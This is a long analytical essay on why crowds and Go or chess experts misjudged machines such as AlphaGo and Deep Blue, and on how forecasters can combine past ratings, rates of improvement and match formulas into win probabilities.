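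The formula covers only how errors scatter around their mean. If everyone also shares a bias b, the expected squared error of the average is b² plus that variance. Suppose a hundred players share a tendency to underrate a program by 300 points, and each adds an independent error of about 100 points. A typical player is then off by about 316 points, and the average of all hundred is off by about 300. Adding another thousand players would barely improve the average.

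### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting majorities comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a group voting on a question with one right answer. If the voters are independent and each has the same probability of being right, above 50%, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time. If each voter's probability is below 50%, a larger group's majority is more likely to be wrong. At 40%, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

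Voters are independent here if, given the true answer, learning that one voter is right does not change the probability that another is right. Independent voters can still agree often, because each responds to the truth.

Dietrich and List point out that jurors in a real trial don't meet this condition, because they all see the same evidence. If the evidence misleads one juror, it will probably mislead the others.

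For example, suppose the public evidence about a match points to the right winner 70% of the time, and each specialist independently reads that evidence correctly 80% of the time. A specialist is then right 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). If the forecasts of 101 such specialists were fully independent, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Because they share the evidence, their majority can't be right more than 70% of the time, however many of them vote.

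The size of the majority doesn't reveal the problem either, because about 80% of the specialists will be in the majority whether the evidence is good or misleading.

Treating the evidence as given and the voters' readings of it as independent doesn't help. In the example, when the evidence is misleading, each specialist has only a 20% chance of being right, so the theorem predicts that a large majority will be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that there is a fundamental tension of this kind between the theorem's requirements that voters be independent and competent.

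### A share of votes is not a probability

Polling people only on who they expect to win can also make a crowd look more confident than any of its members. If everyone gives the champion a 60% chance, the vote for the champion will be unanimous, but if 60% is right, the champion will lose four in ten such matches.

In practice people disagree, but the share of votes still reveals little about how confident they are. Suppose their probabilities for the champion follow a bell curve with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. About 75% of them will then vote for the champion, which is close to Lee's share in the forum poll. The share would be the same if the mean were 52% and the standard deviation 3 points. (The scores that many forum voters chose suggest that they were more confident than either example implies.)

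So a large majority can pick the human even when the crowd sees the match as nearly even. If the machine then wins, the crowd looks foolish, though its average forecast may have been quite good.

### Why specialists make the same mistake

Go professionals judged AlphaGo largely from the same few games against Fan Hui. Those games were out of date by March, so everyone who relied on them erred in the same direction. Knowing Go well did not help the professionals guess how much the program had improved.

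The professionals also judged those games by human standards, as when Myungwan Kim compared AlphaGo's mistakes to those of a 5-dan amateur. A person who makes such mistakes is usually weak in other ways too, but forecasters can infer much less from them about a program. The same is true of Claudico's odd opening bets and the passed pawns that worried Hyatt.

Some arguments also spread from person to person. The superforecaster who gave AlphaGo a 5% chance repeated Kim's opinion, so counting both forecasts would count part of Kim's reasoning twice. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports that some researchers found crowds did worse when participants could communicate, presumably because their errors were no longer independent. But discussion can also spread useful facts, and in a geopolitical forecasting tournament described in *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues,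 2014), people who worked in teams were more accurate than people who worked alone.

A true fact can distort a vote if everyone knows it. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked art professionals to guess the market prices of 90 artworks. The professionals knew that works worth more than $30,000 are rare, so they sensibly guessed low when they weren't sure. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000. The majority vote did so only 10% of the time, because it counted the same background knowledge once for every voter.

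Go professionals knew that no program had ever beaten a top player on equal terms, and each was right to take this into account. But if a hundred professionals back Lee partly for that reason, the reason is no stronger than if one does.

Agreement among specialists still has some value. They know real weaknesses in the machine, and those sometimes decide a match, as they did for Kasparov in 1996 and Komincz in 2019. A specialist who had examined the rules for OpenAI Five's matches in 2018 might have been more doubtful than the Metaculus crowd. Specialists' shared knowledge is most useful when the machine has changed little since they last saw it play.

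### Vivid evidence

People in a majority can share overconfidence as well as a wrong favourite. One possible reason is that people tend to give striking evidence too much weight, as Griffin and Tversky found. In *Decision Under Conflict*, Tversky (1992) gives the example of people reading a letter of recommendation, who attend more to the warmth of the praise than to the writer's credibility. He adds that the same habit makes people underconfident when evidence is unremarkable but reliable.

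A blunder by a Go program is striking, especially to a professional who would never make it, but it carries little weight as evidence about a version five months newer. Information about how fast the developers were improving the program was much less vivid and also uncertain. Griffin and Tversky's explanation fits the professionals' confidence, but nobody has tested it on match forecasts.

Experience doesn't reliably cure overconfidence. According to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, some evidence suggests that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence. All of them regularly learn how their judgments turned out. *Experience Increases Overconfidence* describes a survey of German stock market forecasters who became more overconfident as they gained experience and made correct predictions. Go professionals forecasting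 AlphaGo's match had almost no feedback on forecasts of this kind, so there is little reason to expect them to avoid overconfidence as the oddsmakers do.

### Hope

Many specialists also wanted the human to win. The best evidence that such wishes affect forecasts comes from American football. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) asked fans to predict the winner and margin of each game in the 2008 National Football League season, and paid them more for accurate answers. They analysed the 386 fans who answered at least 14 of the 17 weekly surveys.

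The fans' favourite teams won exactly half their games on average, but the fans picked them to win at least 60% of the time in every week. After the researchers allowed for team strength and how well fans knew the teams, a fan was still 16 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite. The bias was as strong after four months as after four weeks, although the fans got better at telling which games their team would win.

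The bias was largest when the game looked close. When a team had about a 30% chance of winning, according to bookmakers' figures, its fans picked it about half the time. Massey and colleagues describe this as turning unlikely wins into even chances, but the figure of one half is a share of picks, not a probability that any fan stated. Fans also predicted margins that were too favourable to their team, so the bias isn't just a product of asking them to name a winner.

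Some fans may also have picked their team out of loyalty, without believing it would win. Massey and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the bias extended to teams that people merely liked and grew the more fans wanted a particular win. They accepted that even larger payments for accuracy couldn't settle the question, since a fan might bet against their own team to soften the disappointment of a loss.

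These effects are much larger than the slight wishful thinking that Harvey and Reimers found in forecasts of company profits and losses, perhaps because few people care about an invented company as fans care about their football team. Pacific Standard's *Hope, the Quintessential Sports Fan Emotion* reports on a study that found the bias in sports reporters as well as fans. The fans' forecasts for their own teams added up to more than 300 wins, although a season then had only 256 games.

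Go players had a plausible reason to hope Lee would win, but nobody measured how strongly they felt. People can also hope the machine will win, as McCarthy's friends who joined the bet against Levy may have done.

### Public confidence and thin markets

Players have reasons to sound confident in public whatever they think in private. A champion who admits to doubts may disappoint sponsors and spectators, while one who wrongly predicts a 5–0 win loses little by it. Lee Sedol's forecast of 5–0 or 4–1 is therefore weaker evidence of his beliefs than a private bet would have been. When Tetlock studied 284 political and economic experts, he had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part, which suggests that professionals worry about recorded forecasts damaging their reputations.

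Bets are more informative than statements, but they don't measure belief perfectly. Tversky describes experiments with Chip Heath in which people who felt knowledgeable about a subject preferred betting on their own judgment to betting on a game of chance that they thought offered the same odds, and would even pay extra to do so. A Go expert might therefore bet on Lee more readily than their estimate of his chances would justify. Tversky and Heath thought that reminding people of information that others had and they lacked would weaken this preference. DeepMind had such information from its private tests.

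A betting market can in principle correct a mistaken majority, because one well-informed person can outweigh many others by betting more. But that person must exist, be willing to bet and find enough people to take the other side. The odds against Libratus may have come from only a few bets. In a market that small, nobody could have earned much by studying the program, so the odds may have reflected only the poker players' opinion.

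### Asking for probabilities

The simplest way to improve on a poll of favourites is to ask for probabilities. The Good Judgment Project tested this on 113 questions about world events. It required 535 people in its prediction market to state a probability whenever they placed an order, so the researchers could compare the market's prices with the probabilities those people stated.

| Method | Average Brier score |
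|---|---|
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.142 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Stated probabilities, weighted and adjusted | 0.105 |

The scores are halved to match the 0-to-1 scale used for the other forecasts. The best method gave more weight to recent answers and to people with good records, then moved the combined forecast away from 50%. Its advantage over the market could have been luck, but averaging its forecasts with the market price was clearly better than using the price alone. Stated probabilities also did better relative to market prices when buyers and sellers were far apart on price, a sign of a thin market.

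Moving the average away from 50% is called extremizing, and it makes sense when people have different information. If several people each reach 70% from separate evidence, their combined evidence supports a higher figure. Tetlock and colleagues credit the project's extremizing method with a 35% improvement over a simple average.

When people share both their evidence and their error, extremizing makes the forecast worse. Suppose Go professionals had given AlphaGo an average 20% chance of winning. The project's formula squares the odds, so odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 16 and the forecast falls to 6%. Since AlphaGo won, this would worsen the forecast's Brier score from 0.64 to 0.89.

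### Mixing specialists with generalists

A second group helps most if its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose each person's error has variance s², and the errors of two large groups have a correlation of 0.6 within each group but only 0.2 between them. Averaging the two groups' forecasts cuts the error variance from 0.6s² to 0.4s². Adding more people from one group could not achieve this reduction.

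For AlphaGo, averaging a hypothetical 20% from specialists with the forecasting sites' 65% gives 42.5%, for a Brier score of 0.33. That is much better than the specialists' 0.64 but worse than the sites' 0.12. Averaging doesn't require knowing in advance which group to trust.

Track records can help choose the generalists. Each year, Tetlock and colleagues put the top 2% of the project's forecasters into elite teams. These superforecasters stayed ahead the following year, so their success wasn't mainly luck. But those results came from questions about politics and economics. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI by more than the subject experts did, so a panel of generalists also needs people who follow the technology closely.

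### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Prelec and colleagues tried to find a well-informed minority without knowing who belonged to it. They asked people for their own answer and for the share of others they expected to agree with it, then picked the answer that was more popular than people had predicted.

The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be in the minority. "Yes" wins the vote but gets less support than people predicted, so the method correctly picks "no".

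The same reasoning applies to a match. Suppose 90% of specialists would back the champion if the champion were stronger, but only 60% would if the machine were stronger, because some would have noticed its progress. Everyone knows these two figures, and before forming an opinion, everyone thinks there is a 75% chance that the champion is stronger. If the machine is actually stronger, the poll looks like this:

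| | Specialists who back the champion | Specialists who back the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group | 60% | 40% |
| Their probability that the champion is stronger | 82% | 43% |
| Share they expect to back the champion | 85% | 73% |

In the group, 60% back the champion, and the average forecast gives the champion a 66% chance of winning. But the group expects about 80% of its members to back the champion, so the machine is surprisingly popular and the method picks it. If the champion were stronger, 90% would back the champion, more than the predicted 83%, and the method would correctly pick the champion.

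Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions where people also stated their confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. The reduction in errors relative to majority voting ranged from 48% on state capitals to 14% on general knowledge.

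None of those questions was about a future event. The method also picks a favourite without giving a probability, and someone who wants one side to win could manipulate the result by predicting too little support for that side. The forum poll didn't include a question about how members expected others to vote, so we can't tell what the method would have picked in 2016.

The method's most serious limit for such matches is that it can only find knowledge that somebody in the group has. A large group asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania will almost certainly include people who know that the capital is Harrisburg. In early 2016 the people who knew how much AlphaGo had improved worked at DeepMind, and a poll of Go players would probably have included none of them.

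## How should recent improvement be weighed against past results?

People outside a laboratory can't see how much a program has improved since its last public games, but they can estimate it. The simplest estimate adds the expected improvement to the last measured strength:

strength on the day = last measured strength + rate of improvement × time since then

The measured strength and the rate are both uncertain, so each needs an error. If the two errors are independent, the error of the result is

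√(e² + (t × f)²)

where e is the error in the measured strength, f is the error in the rate and t is the time. The errors here are standard deviations, so the true value should lie within one error of the estimate about two times in three.

### An invented example

Suppose a program played at a rating of 2,600 ± 100 in its last public games, has been gaining 40 ± 20 points a month, and will play a champion in five months. The projected gain is 5 × 40 = 200 points, with an error of 5 × 20 = 100, so its projected rating for the match is 2,800 ± 141. Someone who relies only on past results would still estimate 2,600.

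| Months since the last public games | Projected rating | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,600 | ±100 |
| 1 | 2,640 | ±102 |
| 5 | 2,800 | ±141 |
| 10 | 3,000 | ±224 |

Both the projection and the old rating become less accurate with time, but the old rating does so faster. If the figures are sound, after five months the projection will typically be off by 141 points and the old rating by about 245. The old rating is the better guess only if the program has nearly stopped improving, and a rate of zero is two standard errors below the estimate. A sceptic who halves the estimated rate should still forecast a rating of 2,700.

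The error of ±141 is too small if the starting rating and the rate of improvement both depend on the same games. Suppose the forecaster calculated the rate by comparing the last games with a rating of 2,320 ± 100 from seven months earlier. That is a gain of 280 points, or 40 ± 20 a month, as before. Good luck in the last games would then inflate both the starting rating and the rate. The projection is still 2,800, but its error is now ±186.

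### How much the latest games should count

New results sometimes arrive shortly before a match. The Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements, gives a rule for combining them with the projection. The forecaster moves the projection part of the way towards the new measurement. The size of the move, as a fraction of the gap between them, is

weight = p² / (p² + m²)

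where p is the error of the projection and m is the error of the measurement. (Engineers call this fraction the Kalman gain.)

A rating estimated from n games has an error of about 347/√n points if there are no draws and the opponents are of similar strength. Six games therefore give an error of about ±142, nearly the same as the projection's. Suppose the program in the example plays six exhibition games just before the match and performs at 3,000. The projection and the games get equal weight, so the estimate rises from 2,800 to 2,900 and its error falls to ±100.

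Someone who ignored the improvement would start from 2,600 ± 100, give the same six games a weight of only one third, and arrive at 2,733 ± 82. That estimate would be too low, and its uncertainty range too narrow.

The next table shows the weight for other cases. A large error in the projection usually means the program is changing fast or has not played for a long time.

| Error of the projection | Weight of 2 new games | Weight of 6 | Weight of 24 |
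|---|---|---|---|
| ±50 | 4% | 11% | 33% |
| ±141 | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| ±224 | 45% | 71% | 91% |

Two games are weak evidence about a champion whose strength has been stable for years, but they deserve a quarter or more of the weight in a forecast for a program that has been in development for months.

Some rating systems for people work in much the same way. The statistician Mark Glickman invented the Glicko system in the mid-1990s. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) compares its steps to a version of the Kalman filter. Glicko gives every player a rating and a "ratings deviation", which measures how uncertain the rating is. The deviation shrinks when the player competes and grows with time. A new result changes the rating more when the deviation is larger.

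A win can raise an uncertain rating far more than a certain one. In *Examples of Point Changes*, from the table tennis rating service Ratings Central, a player rated 1500 beats an opponent also rated 1500, whose rating is known to within 30 points. The winner gains 6 points if their own rating is also known to within 30 points, but 136 if it is known only to within 200.

A rating with little uncertainty can lag behind a player who is improving fast. *Glicko-Boost* corrects for this by increasing the deviation, the measure of that uncertainty, for any player whose monthly results are so good that luck alone would produce them only about 2.5% of the time. In its example, a fictitious player rated 2075 ± 120 scores 5½ out of 6 against opponents rated between 2250 and 2300. Without the boost, the player's rating would rise to 2265. The boost first raises the deviation to 153, which brings the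 new rating to 2330. That is still far below the player's performance rating of about 2690, because six games are noisy evidence.

### Why ordinary ratings lag behind machines

Glickman's correction adjusts for a surge after it has happened, but doesn't project further improvement. The fictitious player starts the next month at 2330, even if they have been improving steadily for a year. A later version of the system, presented in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (Glickman, 2000), was designed to allow for sudden surges in skill, but it doesn't project further improvement either.

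Most people who design rating systems assume that a player's strength is as likely to fall as to rise. Rémi Coulom, the Go programmer who later doubted AlphaGo, made this assumption in *Whole-History Rating*, which describes a method for estimating a player's strength throughout their career. In his model, strength drifts at random, with an average change of zero. He chose the amount of drift that best predicted the results of about 727,000 games on a Go server. That amount corresponds to a typical change of about 46 points in five months. The program in the invented example gains 200 points, more than four times as much, and always moves in the same direction.

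Coulom's method still predicted later games better than the Elo and Glicko systems, though the margins were small. It picked the winner in 55.8% of 2.3 million games, compared with 55.1% for Elo. He was surprised that so little drift worked best, because many of the server's players were beginners who improved quickly. He thought experienced players had probably outweighed them, and he called the method's failure to allow for different rates of progress an important inaccuracy.

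An ordinary Elo rating can lag far behind an improving program. Suppose the program in the example plays 20 games a month against opponents whose listed rating matches its own, and K is 10. To rise by 40 points a month, its rating must gain 2 points a game, so the program must score 70% where the formula expects 50%. It will score 70% only if it is about 147 points stronger than its listed rating, so the rating stays about that far too low even while it rises as fast as the program improves.

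If the program plays only four games a month and wins them all, its rating can rise by at most 20 points. The rating then falls further behind the program's strength every month. *FIDE Ratings Revisited* criticizes a similar problem in human ratings, where the Elo system "reacts too slowly for fast-improving players".

### Estimating the rate from a few public games

Ratings from two dates give the most direct estimate of the rate of improvement, but the dates must be far enough apart. If each rating has an error of ±100 points, two ratings taken seven months apart give the rate to within 20 points a month. If they are taken two months apart, the error is 71 points a month, which makes the estimate nearly useless. Going back further reduces the error but includes progress from before the developers' current method, when the pace may have been different.

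Computing speed offered another way to estimate the rate of improvement in chess. Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess machine Belle, had it play against itself at different search depths. Regan reports that each extra ply, or move by one side, added about 200 rating points. Searching one ply deeper took such programs about six times as much computation, so doubling the speed added about 0.39 of a ply, or 77 points. Deep Thought's builders expected a similar gain of about 85 points per doubling.

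This method counts only hardware. Regan cites a 2014 experiment in which a then-current chess program running on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware fifty times faster. Fifty times the speed is between five and six doublings, which would have been worth about 430 points at the old rate. Doublings were probably worth less by then, but software had clearly contributed a great deal that positions per second don't measure.

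A forecaster can compare an estimate based on search speed with one based on yearly gains in strength, as Levy did in 1997, but shouldn't add the two, because the yearly gains already include the effect of faster computers.

When a program has hardly played in public, the progress of other programs in the same game is a starting point. It is a less reliable guide when programs improve at very different rates. Suppose other programs gain an average of 5 points a month, and the new program's few results give an estimate of 40 ± 20. If programs' rates usually lie within 10 points of the average, the weighting formula gives 12 points a month. If they usually lie within 40 points, it gives 33. Over five months, the predicted gain is 60 points in the first case and 165 in the second.

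The average pace of earlier Go programs deserved little weight in forecasting AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, because AlphaGo had a different design and far more money behind it. A forecaster who relied on that pace would have wrongly expected AlphaGo to gain less than half an amateur grade in the five months before the match.

### Deep Blue between its two matches

Deep Blue was about 120 rating points behind Kasparov after the 1996 match and had fifteen months to improve before the rematch. The doubling of speed that IBM announced was worth about 80 points (77 to 85). Chess programs' usual gain of about 50 points a year would instead have added about 60. These estimates leave Deep Blue 40 to 60 points behind, so Kasparov's expected score was between 3.3 and 3.5 out of six.

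A forecaster using this model would still have picked the wrong winner, but would have predicted a close match rather than the clear win for Kasparov that most experts expected.

The true increase in speed was probably smaller than IBM's announcement suggested. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, put the 1996 machine's speed at 50 to 100 million positions a second. The 1997 machine had 480 chess chips, up from 216, each somewhat faster, and it averaged 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the rematch. The well-known figure of 200 million was typical only of quiet positions. If we take the midpoint of 75 million for 1996, speed rose by a factor of about 1.7, which was worth roughly 60 rating points.

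Deep Blue's 3½–2½ win implies that it was about 60 rating points ahead of Kasparov, a gain of 180 since 1996. Speed would explain only a third of that gain. But each result comes from just six games, so the error on the gain is about 160 points, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether anything besides speed had changed.

How the developers spent their time is better evidence. Campbell and his colleagues decided after the 1996 match that the machine's search was good enough, and spent most of the next fifteen months on its evaluation function, the part that judges how good a position is. They redesigned it to recognize more than 8,000 features, up from about 6,400. Some of the new features addressed specific problems seen in the games against Kasparov and in practice games against Joel Benjamin. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, Gerald Tesauro, whose backgammon program played as well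 as the best people, helped tune the evaluation with neural networks.

Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version of the machine, played serious practice matches before both contests. Campbell and colleagues report that it scored 2½ out of 6 against three grandmasters before the first contest and 3 out of 4 against two others before the second. If the opponents were equally strong, it had gained about 250 rating points. The error on that estimate is around 200 points, so the results only mildly support a large improvement. Each chip had become about 25% faster, which would add only about 25 points if the small machine still had the same number of chips.

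Regan's own analysis, however, found no sign of improvement. He rated the quality of the moves in both matches by comparing them with the choices of a strong modern chess program, and estimated Deep Blue's play at 2915 ± 200 in 1996 and 2850 ± 190 in 1997. The margins are two standard deviations and just about allow for a gain of 180 points. He also warns that the method measures a player's accuracy more than the difficulty of the problems they set for the opponent. Benjamin's work may have helped Deep Blue mainly by steering it towards positions that were uncomfortable for a person.

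Still, it seems likely that better evaluation contributed a good deal and that speed alone understated the gain. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported both the better evaluation and the increase in speed two days before the rematch. Nobody outside IBM could have said how many points the better evaluation was worth, but leaving it out meant treating it as worth nothing. Adding 40 points for it to the 80 for the announced speed would have made the match even.

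### Plateaus and broken trends

A trend can stop. When Thompson repeated his experiment with his colleague Joe Condon, they found that each extra ply beyond a depth of seven added less playing strength. In 1990 Hans Berliner and his co-authors warned that people had repeatedly overestimated how much more computing power would improve a chess program. They concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Deep Thought's builders published the opposite conclusion the same year, with their projected rating of 3400, and Murray Campbell was a co-author of both papers.

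Deep Blue ended up between the two. It beat the champion within seven years, but its rating was far below 3400, and its developers had put a lot of work into the kind of knowledge that Berliner thought was missing. Regan also describes a 1998 chart by the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, in which chess machines' ratings rise almost linearly with search depth, up to about 2700 for Deep Thought's successor. Moravec placed Deep Blue at only 2700 to 2750 although it searched two plies deeper, so extending the line would have greatly overestimated its rating.

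Chess ratings may also have a ceiling. Regan argues that if the best current programs could draw some share of their games against any opponent, no future player could be rated much above them. For example, if they could draw 10% and lost the rest, they would score 5%, which puts the limit about 510 points above their rating. This is a reason to expect the best machines to improve more slowly, but it doesn't improve a human champion's chances, because the programs near the ceiling passed the best people long ago. A plateau matters for a match forecast only if it comes below the champion's level.

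Machines can even get weaker. Deep Thought's successor began with 24 processors, but some failed over the years and nobody replaced them. A major redesign can also go wrong. The first chips for Deep Blue arrived in September 1995 with several faults, and the team received the corrected version only in January 1996, a month before the match. Another delay of a few weeks could have left Kasparov facing a much weaker machine than the trend implied.

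A new method can also lift results above the trend, as AlphaGo did. Rating models usually handle such jumps badly. Glickman (2001), in *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances*, points out that models with fixed variation over time don't allow for sudden changes in strength. So when developers announce a new method, a forecaster should widen the error on the rate of improvement in both directions. In the invented example, raising that error from 20 to 40 points a month leaves the projection at 2,800 but widens its error to ±224.

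A possible plateau needs different treatment. If there is a one-in-four chance that the program stalled straight after its last games, the average projection falls from 2,800 to 2,750. The two cases are better kept separate, though, because the program's rating is probably near either 2,600 or 2,800 rather than 2,750. Some trend damping is reasonable, but over five months even a substantial risk of a stall removes only a quarter of the expected gain.

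### Ratings earned against other machines

Developers usually measure progress by playing a new version against an old one or against other programs. Regan notes that such games don't connect to the human rating scale. Coulom makes the general point that if two players play only each other, their games show their strength relative to each other but not to anyone else.

A new version that scores 76% against its predecessor is about 200 Elo points stronger in that matchup. It may have gained much less against people, because it may mostly be better at exploiting the old version's faults. It could also have gained more, if the developers fixed a weakness that only people knew how to exploit.

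Deep Thought's successor won the Association for Computing Machinery's computer chess championship in 1991, according to Campbell and colleagues, but scored only 2½ out of 7 against human players at a tournament in Hanover that year. Two years later it beat the Danish national team 3–1, so the Hanover result wasn't evidence of a permanent weakness against people.

The safest remedy is to set the starting level from games against people and use games between machines only to estimate the rate of improvement, which is then discounted. If the forecaster in the invented example thinks half of the gain against other programs will carry over to games against people, the rate falls to 20 points a month and the projection to 2,700. The right discount depends on the game and the program, and a few recent games against strong people would be more useful than any general rule.

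## How is an estimate of strength turned into a probability of winning the match?

The Elo formula turns a rating difference into an expected score for one game. To forecast a match, a forecaster also has to combine several games, allow for errors in the ratings, and consider things that ratings leave out, such as the rules of the match and what the developers know.

### From one game to five

Suppose there are no draws, and the machine has the same chance p of winning each game, whatever happened in the others. Its chance of losing a game is q = 1 − p, and its chance of winning most of five games is

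10p³q² + 5p⁴q + p⁵

The three terms are the chances of winning exactly three, four and five games. Three wins and two losses can occur in ten different orders, and four wins and one loss in five. The formula assumes that the players finish all five games, as AlphaGo and Lee Sedol did, but stopping after one side's third win would not change who wins the match.

If the program has an invented rating of 2,600 and the champion it plays has one of 2,800, the program has a 24% chance of winning each game. Its chances of winning exactly three, four and five games out of five are then about 0.080, 0.013 and 0.001, so it wins the match about 9% of the time. If the program were also rated 2,800, it would win the match half the time.

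The weaker side has a better chance in a short match, because luck has fewer games in which to even out. The same program would win a best-of-three match about 15% of the time. A forecaster who uses the Elo formula's single-game figure of 24% as the forecast for a five-game match gives the program more than twice the chance it should have.

### Averaging over uncertain strength

If the program's rating is estimated at 2,600 ± 100, the forecaster should work out its chance of winning the match at each possible rating, then average those chances, weighting each by how likely the rating is. The program would have a 3% chance at 2,500 and a 25% chance at 2,700. Compared with a rating of 2,600, the higher rating adds 16 percentage points, while the lower one removes only 7. The weighted average is about 13.5%, so allowing for uncertainty in the rating raises the underdog's estimated chance of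 winning.

It hurts the favourite by the same amount, as the table shows.

| Program's rating minus champion's | Chance of winning, no error | Error of ±100 | Error of ±200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −200 | 9% | 14% | 21% |
| −100 | 25% | 29% | 35% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| +100 | 75% | 71% | 65% |

The error here is the error in the difference between the two ratings, so it is larger if the champion's rating is uncertain too.

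The order of the steps matters. Averaging the chance of winning a single game first, then putting the resulting 25.5% into the match formula, gives only 11%. This is too low because the program has the same unknown strength in all five games. If it is stronger than expected in the first game, it will be in the other four too.

### What draws change

In chess, the forecaster needs separate chances of winning, drawing and losing each game. In Berg's model, a player who has Black and is about 200 points weaker wins 7% of games and draws 34%, for an expected score of 24%. If those chances held for five games, the weaker player would win the match only 2% of the time and tie it 5% of the time.

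Draws hurt the underdog because they reduce the role of luck. If the expected score is E and the chance of a draw is d, the variance of the score in one game is E(1 − E) − d/4. Here draws reduce it from 0.18 to 0.10. A forecaster who ignores draws will therefore overestimate the weaker side's chance of winning the match. The forecaster also has to specify how a tied match counts, especially when the number of games is even.

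### AlphaGo's chances without improvement

Go has almost no draws, so the simple formula works for AlphaGo. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives the October 2015 version a rating of 3,140, on a scale anchored to Fan Hui's rating of 2,908 on the public list goratings.org. Forecasters at the time quoted Lee's rating on that list as 3,515.

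AlphaGo was therefore 375 points behind Lee, which gave it about a 10% chance of winning each game and about a 1% chance of winning the match. The superforecaster whose final forecast was 5% had also put an unimproved AlphaGo's chance of winning the match at about 1%, so his starting point agreed with the published ratings.

AlphaGo's rating of 3,140 is uncertain. It beat Fan in eight of ten games, counting the unofficial ones, which alone implies a lead over him of about 240 points, with an error of about 140. The rating list may also have exaggerated the gap between Fan and Lee. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, a forum member distrusted the list because it put Andy Liu 300 points above Fan and ahead of several famous professionals. If Fan's rating should have been 100 points higher, so should AlphaGo's, and its chance of beating Lee rises to about 4%. Allowing for an error of ±150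 points in the rating difference has about the same effect.

### The improvement AlphaGo needed

AlphaGo had to gain 375 points to make the match even, or 75 a month for five months. Silver and colleagues treat 230 points as roughly one amateur grade, so this was a little over a grade and a half.

One member of the forum put AlphaGo at about 3 dan in February 2015 and 8 dan or more in October. A gain of five grades in eight months is about 144 points a month. Even half that rate, 72 points a month, would bring AlphaGo almost level with Lee. But the member expected diminishing returns, and the conversion from amateur grades to points may not hold at professional level. The table shows AlphaGo's chance of beating Lee at different rates of improvement, with an error of ±150 points in the starting rating and ±40 points a month in any assumed improvement.

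| Assumed gain per month | Projected rating in March 2016 | Chance of beating Lee |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3,140 ± 150 | 4% |
| 50 ± 40 | 3,390 ± 250 | 33% |
| 72 ± 40 | 3,500 ± 250 | 48% |

These rates are assumptions, but an outsider could have made them in February 2016. The forecast depends almost entirely on the assumed rate of improvement. Anyone who gave AlphaGo less than a 10% chance of winning needed to be fairly sure that it would improve much more slowly than it apparently had before October.

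AlphaGo's developers later published ratings of 3,739 for the version that played Lee and 3,144 for the October version (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). A chart from DeepMind (2017) shows about the same figures, rounded to 3,700 and 3,100. The program gained 595 points between the two versions, or about 119 a month. With a rating of 3,739 against Lee's 3,515, AlphaGo would win 78% of games and 93% of matches.

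No outsider could have known that rating before the match. It also depends on the result, because Silver and colleagues used the match against Lee to set the scale. Ratings from games between versions of AlphaGo would otherwise have been unrealistically high. A 4–1 win implies a lead of 240 points, which would put Lee at 3,499, very close to his listed rating. The 93% therefore mostly reflects the result of the match.

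The description of what DeepMind had changed is better evidence that the improvement was real. The October version learned to evaluate positions by studying games that one of its neural networks had played without any search. The March version learned from fast games played by the full program, and the developers repeated this process several times. They also used faster chips and larger networks, though the new networks had 12 main layers, roughly as many as before. If Coulom was right that this depth limited how far information could travel across the board, AlphaGo still had that limitation when it beat Lee.

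### The challenge as evidence

Developers can test a program privately before they challenge a champion, so the challenge is evidence about how those tests went. A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to work out how much this evidence should change the forecast. The forecaster writes the machine's probability of winning as odds, then multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the machine will win than if it will lose.

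Suppose a forecaster gives the machine a 20% chance of winning, or odds of 1 to 4. If developers issue a challenge 60% of the time when their machine would win and 30% of the time when it would lose, a challenge doubles the odds to 2 to 4, which is a probability of 33%. The same doubling would raise the middle forecast for AlphaGo in the table from 33% to 50%.

Some people noticed this evidence in 2016. Kierulf wrote that Google had expressed confidence and chosen both the opponent and the timing. Google DeepMind (2016) quoted Lee Changho as believing that the company had challenged Lee Sedol because it saw a chance of winning. Kierulf and Lee Changho still picked Lee Sedol. Their picks can be consistent with the evidence, because doubling the machine's odds makes it the favourite only if it already had at least a 33% chance.

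The same press document lists questions that journalists might ask. One, addressed to the Korean Go association, is worded as if DeepMind expected a 50:50 chance. If DeepMind did expect even odds, that would be more informative than the challenge alone, but the question isn't a statement by the company.

A challenge is weaker evidence when the developers gain something even by losing. According to a common view cited in another of the listed questions, Google would be "the winner anyway" because the match would help it strengthen its lead in AI technology. If a company would challenge a champion whatever its tests showed, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast shouldn't change.

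A challenge hardly guarantees a win. In 15 well-known public contests between 1978 and 2026, machines won seven. The losers were Chess 4.7, Deep Thought, Deep Blue in 1996, Polaris in 2007, Claudico, OpenAI Five in 2018, AlphaStar in its live game and OpenAI's entry at AtCoder in 2025. Still, seven out of 15, or about 47%, is much better than the 20% chance that the betting odds gave Libratus.

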